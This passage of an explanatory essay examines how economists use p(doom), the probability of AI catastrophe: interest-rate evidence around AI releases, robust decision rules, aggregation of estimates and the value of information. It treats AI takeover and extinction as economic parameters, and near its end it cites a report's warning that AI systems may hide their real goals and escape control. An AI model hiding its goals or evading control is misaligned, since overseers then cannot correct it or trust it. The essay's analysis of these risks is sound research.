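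That is roughly a tenth of the decline Andrews and Farboodi found. The two studies measure different rates. Yields in the longer windows also began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access. But a longer window captures the effects of more unrelated news, so we can be more confident that yields fell than that they fell by 0.1 points.

### Why might good news for AI lower rates?

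Safe interest rates could fall during an AI boom if the gains go to few people. In a model by Maresca, summarized in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI may shift wealth towards people who own risky assets. Workers who expect to lose income would then save more, and their demand for safe bonds could push rates down.

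This result depends on how people come to share in the gains. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) presented an earlier model in which households control AI labour according to how wealthy they are when it is invented. In that model, interest rates rise substantially before the technology arrives.

Rates could also fall if most people expected to gain. Rich households save a larger share of their income, so a boom that mainly enriched them would increase the supply of savings.

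Uncertainty about growth also encourages saving. If yearly growth varies randomly, the interest-rate rule has an extra term, −½θ² times the variance of growth. To cancel the 8 points from a boom at θ = 1, consumption growth would need a standard deviation of 40 percentage points a year, far more than any rich country experiences. Uncertainty about whether a boom will happen has a more realistic effect. In the table above, a 50% chance of a boom adds 1.7 points to the thirty-year rate, whereas a certain boom with the same average growth would add 2.7. But Andrews and Farboodi find that changes in uncertainty explain very little of the decline around releases.

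*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung, Lustig and Paron, 2026) offers an explanation in which investors do expect faster growth. That growth would raise tax revenue and make American government debt safer, so investors would accept a lower yield. In *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, the bond manager PIMCO also expects better public finances and precautionary saving to hold rates down. However, if investors had come to see the debt as much safer, the price of insurance against an American default should have fallen around the releases, and it showed no strong pattern.

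Whether a model is open or closed may matter too. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) compares releases of open models, which anyone can download, with releases of closed models, which stay under the developer's control. According to Andrews and Farboodi, yields rose around the open releases and fell around the closed ones. This would be consistent with investors expecting open models to spread the gains more widely, but it doesn't establish that they do.

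A boom might also leave interest rates unchanged. Chow and colleagues accept that if new products kept an extra dollar valuable to people as they grew richer, faster growth would give them no reason to save less, though the danger of extinction would still give them one.

### Real rates since 2020

The natural rate in the United States rose by about one percentage point between its low in 2020–21 and 2025, after decades of decline. By the rule, this could mean that investors came to expect one more point of growth or a 1% yearly hazard. Christensen and Rudebusch conclude that AI news doesn't explain the rise, because the rate fell around AI releases. They also find that most of the rise came between 2021 and 2023, and ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022. Investors also learn about AI on other days, so the falls around releases don't prove that AI had no effect.

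News about government budgets accounted for about 20% of the increase, though Christensen and Rudebusch think that is probably an overestimate. They cite earlier research in which each increase in the projected deficit of 1% of GDP raised long-term real rates by about 0.25 percentage points. An increase of 4% of GDP would therefore raise rates by about one percentage point, the same effect as a 1% yearly risk of extinction.

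Investment in AI can also raise interest rates, even if lenders expect neither abundance nor extinction, because companies that borrow to build data centres compete with other borrowers for savings. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, raised his estimate of the long-run rate modestly in 2025 because of higher productivity.

Even so, Klein argued in *AI, Productivity, and Rates* (August 2026) that real rates were lower than a sustained productivity boom would justify. He compared the present with the boom that began in the mid-1990s, when productivity grew by 3.6% a year instead of 1.7%. If he's right, bond investors weren't expecting a repeat of that boom, let alone growth of 10% or 30%.

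Corporate spending suggests more optimism. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) infers high expected growth from technology companies' investment in AI and from industry forecasts, though with great uncertainty. The companies' managers may expect more from AI than bondholders do.

Interest rates are least informative about extinction risks of the size most researchers report. A 10% chance of extinction by 2100, spread evenly over the remaining years, would add about 0.14 points to the real rate. Christensen and Rudebusch's four estimates of the natural rate differ by about a point, so nobody could detect such a small effect.

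## Should economic models use p(doom) as a parameter?

Neither surveys nor bond prices give economists a reliable probability of catastrophe, and Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that such estimates are too unreliable to inform policy. Even an accurate p(doom) could be the wrong number to put into a model, because the forecaster may have estimated a different risk from the one the economist is modeling.

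### The risk depends on policy

People who estimate p(doom) usually allow for how they expect governments and laboratories to respond. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that each estimate reflects someone's views on how well governments will cope, how soon advanced AI will arrive, and how hard it will be to align. An estimate of 2% may therefore already include the effect of future safety research.

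Jones's model of safety spending uses the risk if nobody spends anything, whereas a forecaster's p(doom) may already account for safety work. Suppose a forecaster gives a p(doom) of 2% and expects safety work to remove a quarter of the risk. Without that work, her estimate would be about 2.7%. In the corrected version of Jones's baseline, spending is worthwhile only if the initial risk is above about 2.4%. An economist who enters her 2% will therefore conclude that the best budget is zero, even though her estimate assumes that people will spend money on safety.

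Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a similar objection in a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*. He wants people to give "action-conditional doom", the probability of doom given a particular course of action, or, better still, to name the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. A reply, *Re “What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?”*, points out that some probability of extinction remains under any policy, and asks whether he means a policy that lowers the risk to 50%, 10%, 1% or zero. This shows that his question can't be answered without probabilities either. A planner needs a separate estimate for each policy. Two forecasters could both give 10% today, but if one thinks regulation would lower it to 1% and the other to 9%, they should disagree about regulation.

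Even an estimate of p(doom) under a particular policy can mislead. If governments would agree to a pause only after a frightening accident, futures with a pause could be more dangerous on average than futures without one, even if pausing always reduces the risk. The planner needs to estimate how much the pause itself would change the risk.

### Danger and benefit come together

Jones expects AI's benefits and dangers to go together, so it is a mistake to compare the benefits of a boom with someone's overall p(doom). That figure includes futures in which AI never becomes powerful and so causes neither a boom nor doom.

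The solution is to make both depend on the same event. In Growiec and Prettner's four-step tree, let q be the probability that transformative AI arrives and takes over, and let d be the probability of doom once it has. Suppose doom is immediate, and that growth without takeover is the same whether or not people allow the technology. Allowing it gives expected welfare of

q × (1 − d) × W(boom) + (1 − q) × W(no takeover)

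Stopping it gives W(no takeover) for certain. Allowing it is better if (1 − d) × W(boom) exceeds W(no takeover), and q drops out.

This makes some large disagreements about p(doom) irrelevant. Growiec and Prettner illustrate the superforecasters' p(doom) of 0.38% with a q of 2%, and Elon Musk's 10–20% with a q of 80%. Both illustrations use a d of 19%, so a planner should make the same decision in either case, even though the two p(doom) figures differ by a factor of 40.

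The probability of takeover still matters for other decisions. A planner would pay much more for safety research if takeover were likely. And if stopping AI also meant giving up useful systems that would never have taken over, a low q would be a reason to go ahead.

### Timing and severity

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* expresses expected loss as the probability of an event multiplied by the average loss if it happens. A p(doom) figure gives only the probability, and the same figure can refer to very different losses.

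The table converts each of four meanings of "10%" into an equally bad risk of immediate extinction after takeover. It uses the corrected version of Growiec and Prettner's model, with θ = 1.5 and a 3% discount rate. At these values, the planner accepts an immediate risk of up to 16%.

| Meaning of a 10% p(doom) | Equivalent immediate risk |
|---|---|
| Extinction at takeover, given takeover | 10% |
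| Extinction at takeover, with a 50% chance of takeover | 20% |
| Extinction 50 years after takeover, given takeover | 2.3% |
| Half extinction at takeover and half disempowerment that costs people a fifth of their welfare, given takeover | 6% |

The planner should refuse in the second case and go ahead in the others. An economist can avoid the ambiguity by using several inputs instead of one, but then someone has to estimate them all. The loss from disempowerment is especially hard to quantify because it depends on what people value as well as on what happens.

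### Unknown probabilities

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they don't. A gambler at a roulette wheel faces risk, but one who bets on a wheel with an unknown number of red slots faces what economists now call Knightian uncertainty. According to *Credible Social Planning under Uncertainty*, economists have generally assumed that a planner knows enough to work out the best action, although the consequences of decisions are often highly uncertain. *An integral transformation approach to differential games* (2025) suggests that the standard approach may be unsuitable for climate change, which has no precedent. The same reasoning applies at least as strongly to superhuman AI.

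Several rules can guide a planner who doesn't trust any single probability. Suppose she would launch an AI if its extinction risk were below 4%, and that the plausible estimates run from 0.1% to 20%. Mudekereza (2025), in *Robust Social Planning*, considers rules of the form

value = α × (welfare under the worst plausible belief) + (1 − α) × (welfare under the best)

where α measures caution. With α = 1, the planner considers only the worst belief. She acts as though the risk were 20% and refuses. With α = 0.15, she acts as though it were 3.1% and launches. The decision changes when α is just under 0.2.

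She could also try to limit regret, the difference between what she gets and what the best choice would have given her. Suppose welfare is 100 after a successful launch and 96 without one. If the risk is really 0.1%, her regret from refusing is 3.9 points. If it is 20%, her regret from launching is 16. Refusing keeps her largest possible regret smaller, so under this rule she should refuse. A similar rule favoured caution in climate policy. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), which used 100 model structures, limiting regret led to faster emission cuts than averaging the models.

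A third approach, robust control, starts from the planner's best estimate. She imagines an opponent who can make her model worse, but who pays a higher price the further he moves it from that estimate. With a standard measure of distance between models, she then treats a launch with an estimated risk p as though the risk were

(1/a) × ln(1 − p + p × e^a)

where a measures how much she distrusts her model. If p is 1%, she acts as though it were 3.1% when a is 2, and 18% when a is 5.

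All of these rules require judgement. Somebody has to choose α or a, which no experiment can measure for decisions about extinction, and decide which estimates are plausible. In the survey that Kauk used, AI researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 100%, so a planner who guarded against the worst of them would never launch anything. *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026) finds a worst-case rule "overly conservative" even for an ordinary investor.

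Guarding against the worst case can sometimes mean launching AI, because refusing could also be dangerous, for example if AI would have prevented a nuclear war. If the worst plausible risk from other causes were 25%, and AI would remove it, welfare in the worst case would be 72 without a launch and 80 with one, so the most cautious rule would favour launching.

### Combining estimates that disagree

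Economists often average the available estimates, but the result depends on what they average. The ordinary mean of 0.1% and 20% is 10%. The geometric mean of the odds is

√(0.001001 × 0.25) = 0.0158

which corresponds to a probability of 1.6%. With a 4% cut-off, the planner should refuse if she uses the first method and launch if she uses the second.

The ordinary mean is right if she thinks one of the two forecasters is correct and gives each a 50% chance of being the correct one. The chance of extinction from a launch is then half of 0.1% plus half of 20%. The geometric mean is more reasonable if both forecasters are estimating the same risk and are as likely to overestimate it by a given factor as to underestimate it by that factor. Its serious weakness is that a single answer of 0% makes the combined estimate zero, however many people disagree.

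Mudekereza considers whether a planner should combine people's beliefs at all. His theory is general, and he mentions disagreement among AI experts only as an opening example. The planner wants to do what is best for everyone, but worries that everyone's beliefs might be wrong. He proves that, under some further conditions, if she puts robustness first, she adopts one person's belief as her own and never averages. An average is defective for such a planner because its weights would depend on the policy she was considering, and because it would be a statistical artefact that may match nobody's understanding of the world.

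According to the abstract of the 2026 revision, now called *Robust Aggregation of Preferences*, the planner can combine beliefs if people want different things and have some beliefs in common. Estimates of p(doom) can fail the second condition. If one forecaster considers anything from 0.01% to 1% plausible and another anything from 5% to 40%, they have no estimate in common. The planner then has to follow one of them, and the theorem gives her no reason to think that forecaster is right.

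### Can unlikely extremes decide everything?

*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) shows that very unlikely outcomes can dominate a cost-benefit analysis. This result, the dismal theorem, applies when the harm from ever worse outcomes grows faster than their probability shrinks. For example, with the usual utility function and θ = 2, each tenfold fall in consumption makes the loss of utility about ten times larger. The total expected loss is infinite if each further tenfold fall is a fifth as likely as the last, because each then adds twice as much to the total as the one before, but finite if each is a twentieth as likely, because the additions then halve. Weitzman argues that people have too little data on extreme outcomes to rule out the infinite case.

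William Nordhaus (2011) replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* that the theorem holds only if the probabilities of extreme outcomes shrink slowly enough and the value of extra consumption rises without limit as people approach zero consumption. Anyone with such preferences would give up almost everything to remove the tiniest chance of zero consumption. Real people don't behave this way, since workers accept small risks of death for modest pay.

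The models of AI risk fail the second condition. Growiec and Prettner assume that consumption never falls below subsistence and that death has a utility of zero, so with a positive discount rate, extinction is a finite loss. The same problem can still arise from the potential gains. With θ at 1 or below, a small chance of unlimited wealth can outweigh almost certain extinction, a result that Jones found unappealing.

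A weaker version of Weitzman's point does apply to p(doom). Suppose a planner is 90% sure that the risk is 0.1% but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 50%. Her overall risk is 5.1%, and almost all of it comes from the 50% estimate, which she thinks is probably wrong. For a decision with a 4% cut-off, she would gain little from refining the 0.1% estimate and should instead examine the arguments for the 50%.

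### Several catastrophes at once

A p(doom) figure also treats AI in isolation. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that a project to prevent one catastrophe can't be judged separately from the others if the projects are large. Suppose that θ is 2 and society faces three catastrophes that would each reduce consumption. It would permanently give up 40% of its consumption to avert any one of them, and averting each costs 30%. Each project is worthwhile alone. In their model, if society averts n of them, the net benefit is equivalent to multiplying consumption by

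(1 + 0.67n) / 1.43^n

Averting one catastrophe yields a gain of 17%, averting two yields 14% and averting all three yields 3%. Society should therefore avert only one. Paying for that project makes people poorer, so giving up another 30% of their consumption hurts more.

Reducing one extinction risk can make reducing another more valuable, since protecting humanity from AI achieves little if something else will soon kill everyone. Suppose two separate causes each create a hazard of 1% a year, the discount rate is 1% and yearly welfare is constant. The future is then worth about 33 years of present welfare. Removing one hazard raises this to 50 years, and removing the other as well raises it to 100, so the second removal is worth three times as much as the first.

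Jones accepts that other extinction risks could affect how much to spend on AI safety, but thinks they are probably too small to change his results much. The costs of other projects could matter more. If society also has to pay for pandemic defences and arms control, a budget based on p(doom) alone could be too large.

### The case for using a number

The best defence of p(doom) is that people can't avoid acting on some probability. If launching an AI is worthwhile only when the risk of doom is below 4%, a government that allows the launch is acting as though the risk were below that, whether or not its officials name a figure. A stated estimate at least gives critics something to challenge. But a decision shows only which side of the cut-off the implied probability is on. It also may not reflect anyone's considered judgement, because competition can lead firms to launch an AI that none of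 them would have launched without rivals.

Lashkari accepts that the inputs to Jones's spending model are hugely uncertain, but argues that economists shouldn't abandon important problems for lack of data. Chevalier calls the case for significant investment in safety "incontrovertible", given experts' forecasts. This conclusion depends on how accurate those forecasts are and how effective the spending would be.

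Growiec says that journals rejected his paper with Prettner seven times without sending it to reviewers. When a journal finally sent it out, the reviewers objected that the probabilities were subjective and had no empirical support. He replied that measuring p(doom) would require past cases in which humanity lost control of a superhuman AI and went extinct, and that the paper's central argument doesn't rely on any specific probability. This is Growiec's own account. The paper's April 2026 version thanks an editor and two reviewers for their suggestions.

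His second reply is only partly right. Growiec and Prettner avoid estimating p(doom) when they ask how much risk a planner would tolerate, as does Jones's second model. But to apply the answer, someone must still judge whether the actual risk exceeds the level the planner would tolerate. The amount the planner would pay for safety also depends on the probability, as the calculation for Yann LeCun's estimate showed.

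### Which inputs matter?

Solving for the acceptable risk makes it easier to see when the other inputs matter. The table uses Jones's formula for an immediate singularity, starting from θ = 2, a life-year worth six years of consumption and a cut-off of 7.1%. Each row changes one input.

| Input | Values | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Risk aversion θ | 1.5 to 3 | 17% to 2.6% |
| Value of a life-year | 4.5 to 11 years of consumption | 9.1% to 4.2% |
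| Discounting, including mortality | 1% to 4% a year | 4.8% to 9.5% |
| Growth without AI | 1% to 3% a year | 9.5% to 5.7% |
| AI halves mortality | No or yes | 7.1% or 30% |

Someone who puts the risk of launching at 0.4% should launch in every row, and someone who puts it at 50% should refuse in every row, so the economists' arguments about risk aversion and discounting don't affect either decision. But someone who puts it at 10%, the median answer in the latest AI Impacts survey, should launch in some rows and refuse in others.

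Sensitivity analysis can also mislead planners about what to do under uncertainty. In each of Jones's 10 million simulations of safety spending, the planner knows the inputs and chooses the best budget for them. A real planner has to choose a single budget without knowing the inputs. Suppose the first dollar spent on safety is equally likely to bring benefits worth $1.80 or nothing. The best budget is positive in half the simulations, so the average of these budgets is positive too. But the real planner expects only 90 cents back from that dollar and should spend nothing. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) similarly argues that, in climate models, repeated random simulations don't account for a planner's aversion to uncertainty.

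### Thresholds, scenarios and hazard functions

Thresholds are most useful when all the plausible estimates of p(doom) fall on the same side of them. If halving mortality made a 30% risk acceptable, a planner faced with estimates of 0.1% and 20% could go ahead without deciding which was right. If the threshold were 4%, she would have to decide between the estimates first.

Sometimes the threshold itself contains the probability. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calculates how valuable AGI must be before a planner for two rival players should deploy it:

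(I + 2 × (1 − π) × D) / π

Here, I is the cost of deployment, π is the probability that deployment is safe, and D is each player's loss from a catastrophe. If I is 1 and D is 100, the required value rises from about 3 to about 23 as π falls from 99% to 90%. A planner needs an estimate of π to use this threshold.

Analysts can compare scenarios without first assigning them probabilities. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad) discusses robust decision-making, a method developed at the RAND Corporation around 2000. Analysts run a computer model with many combinations of assumptions and look for policies that do acceptably well across them, even if no policy is best in all of them. This can show that a policy works only if, say, alignment turns out to be easy. But a policy that does well in 90 of 100 scenarios isn't necessarily better than one that does well in 70, because the ten scenarios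 where it fails could be more likely than the other 90 combined. Once analysts decide how much those failures matter, they are using probabilities again.

A hazard function solves the problem of timing by giving the risk for each year, but economists must then choose both its shape and its size without observations of either.

Modelers have to be careful when combining hazards. Suppose an extinction hazard of 0.01% a year and one of 2% seem equally plausible. If one of the two is true, humanity's chance of surviving a century is 56%, the average of its chances under each hazard. Using the average hazard, about 1% a year, would wrongly give 37%. The longer people survive, the more likely it is that the true hazard is the low one, so the planner's expected hazard should fall over time even though both possible hazards are constant.

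### What is it worth to find out?

Estimates of p(doom), and research into it, matter only if they could change a decision. Suppose the planner with the 4% cut-off gives equal weight to 0.1% and 20%. Her overall risk is 10%, so she refuses to launch and her welfare is 96. If she could find out which estimate was right before deciding, she would launch in half the cases, and her expected welfare would rise to almost 98. The information would be worth about half as much as a risk-free boom.

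Less reliable information can be worth nothing. If every safe system passes a test but the test catches only half of the dangerous ones, the risk after a pass is still 6.7%, so she refuses anyway. A pass would change her mind only if the test caught more than three quarters of the dangerous systems.

Testing whether AI would cause extinction can also be dangerous. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) points out that nobody should test the hypothesis directly unless they are already confident it is false, and that even indirect evidence typically requires building powerful AI. In the example, a 2% chance that the test caused extinction would cancel the benefit of a perfect answer. This favours research that doesn't require more powerful systems, such as theory or experiments on existing models.

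Waiting for evidence is reasonable only if the evidence arrives in time. *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) proposes that an automated decision-maker start cautiously and become less cautious as it learns about its surroundings. But experience with today's AI may not apply to much more capable systems. *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* gives a financial example of this problem, where an investment rule designed to limit regret adapted too closely to early returns and failed to adjust when conditions changed.

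The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists open questions about loss of control, including which capabilities an AI would need, how often current systems are misaligned and whether alignment gets easier or harder as they improve. Better answers could change a planner's estimate of p(doom) more than another survey would. The report also warns that if AI progresses extremely rapidly and systems often hide their real goals, waiting until the risk is clear might not leave enough time to control it.
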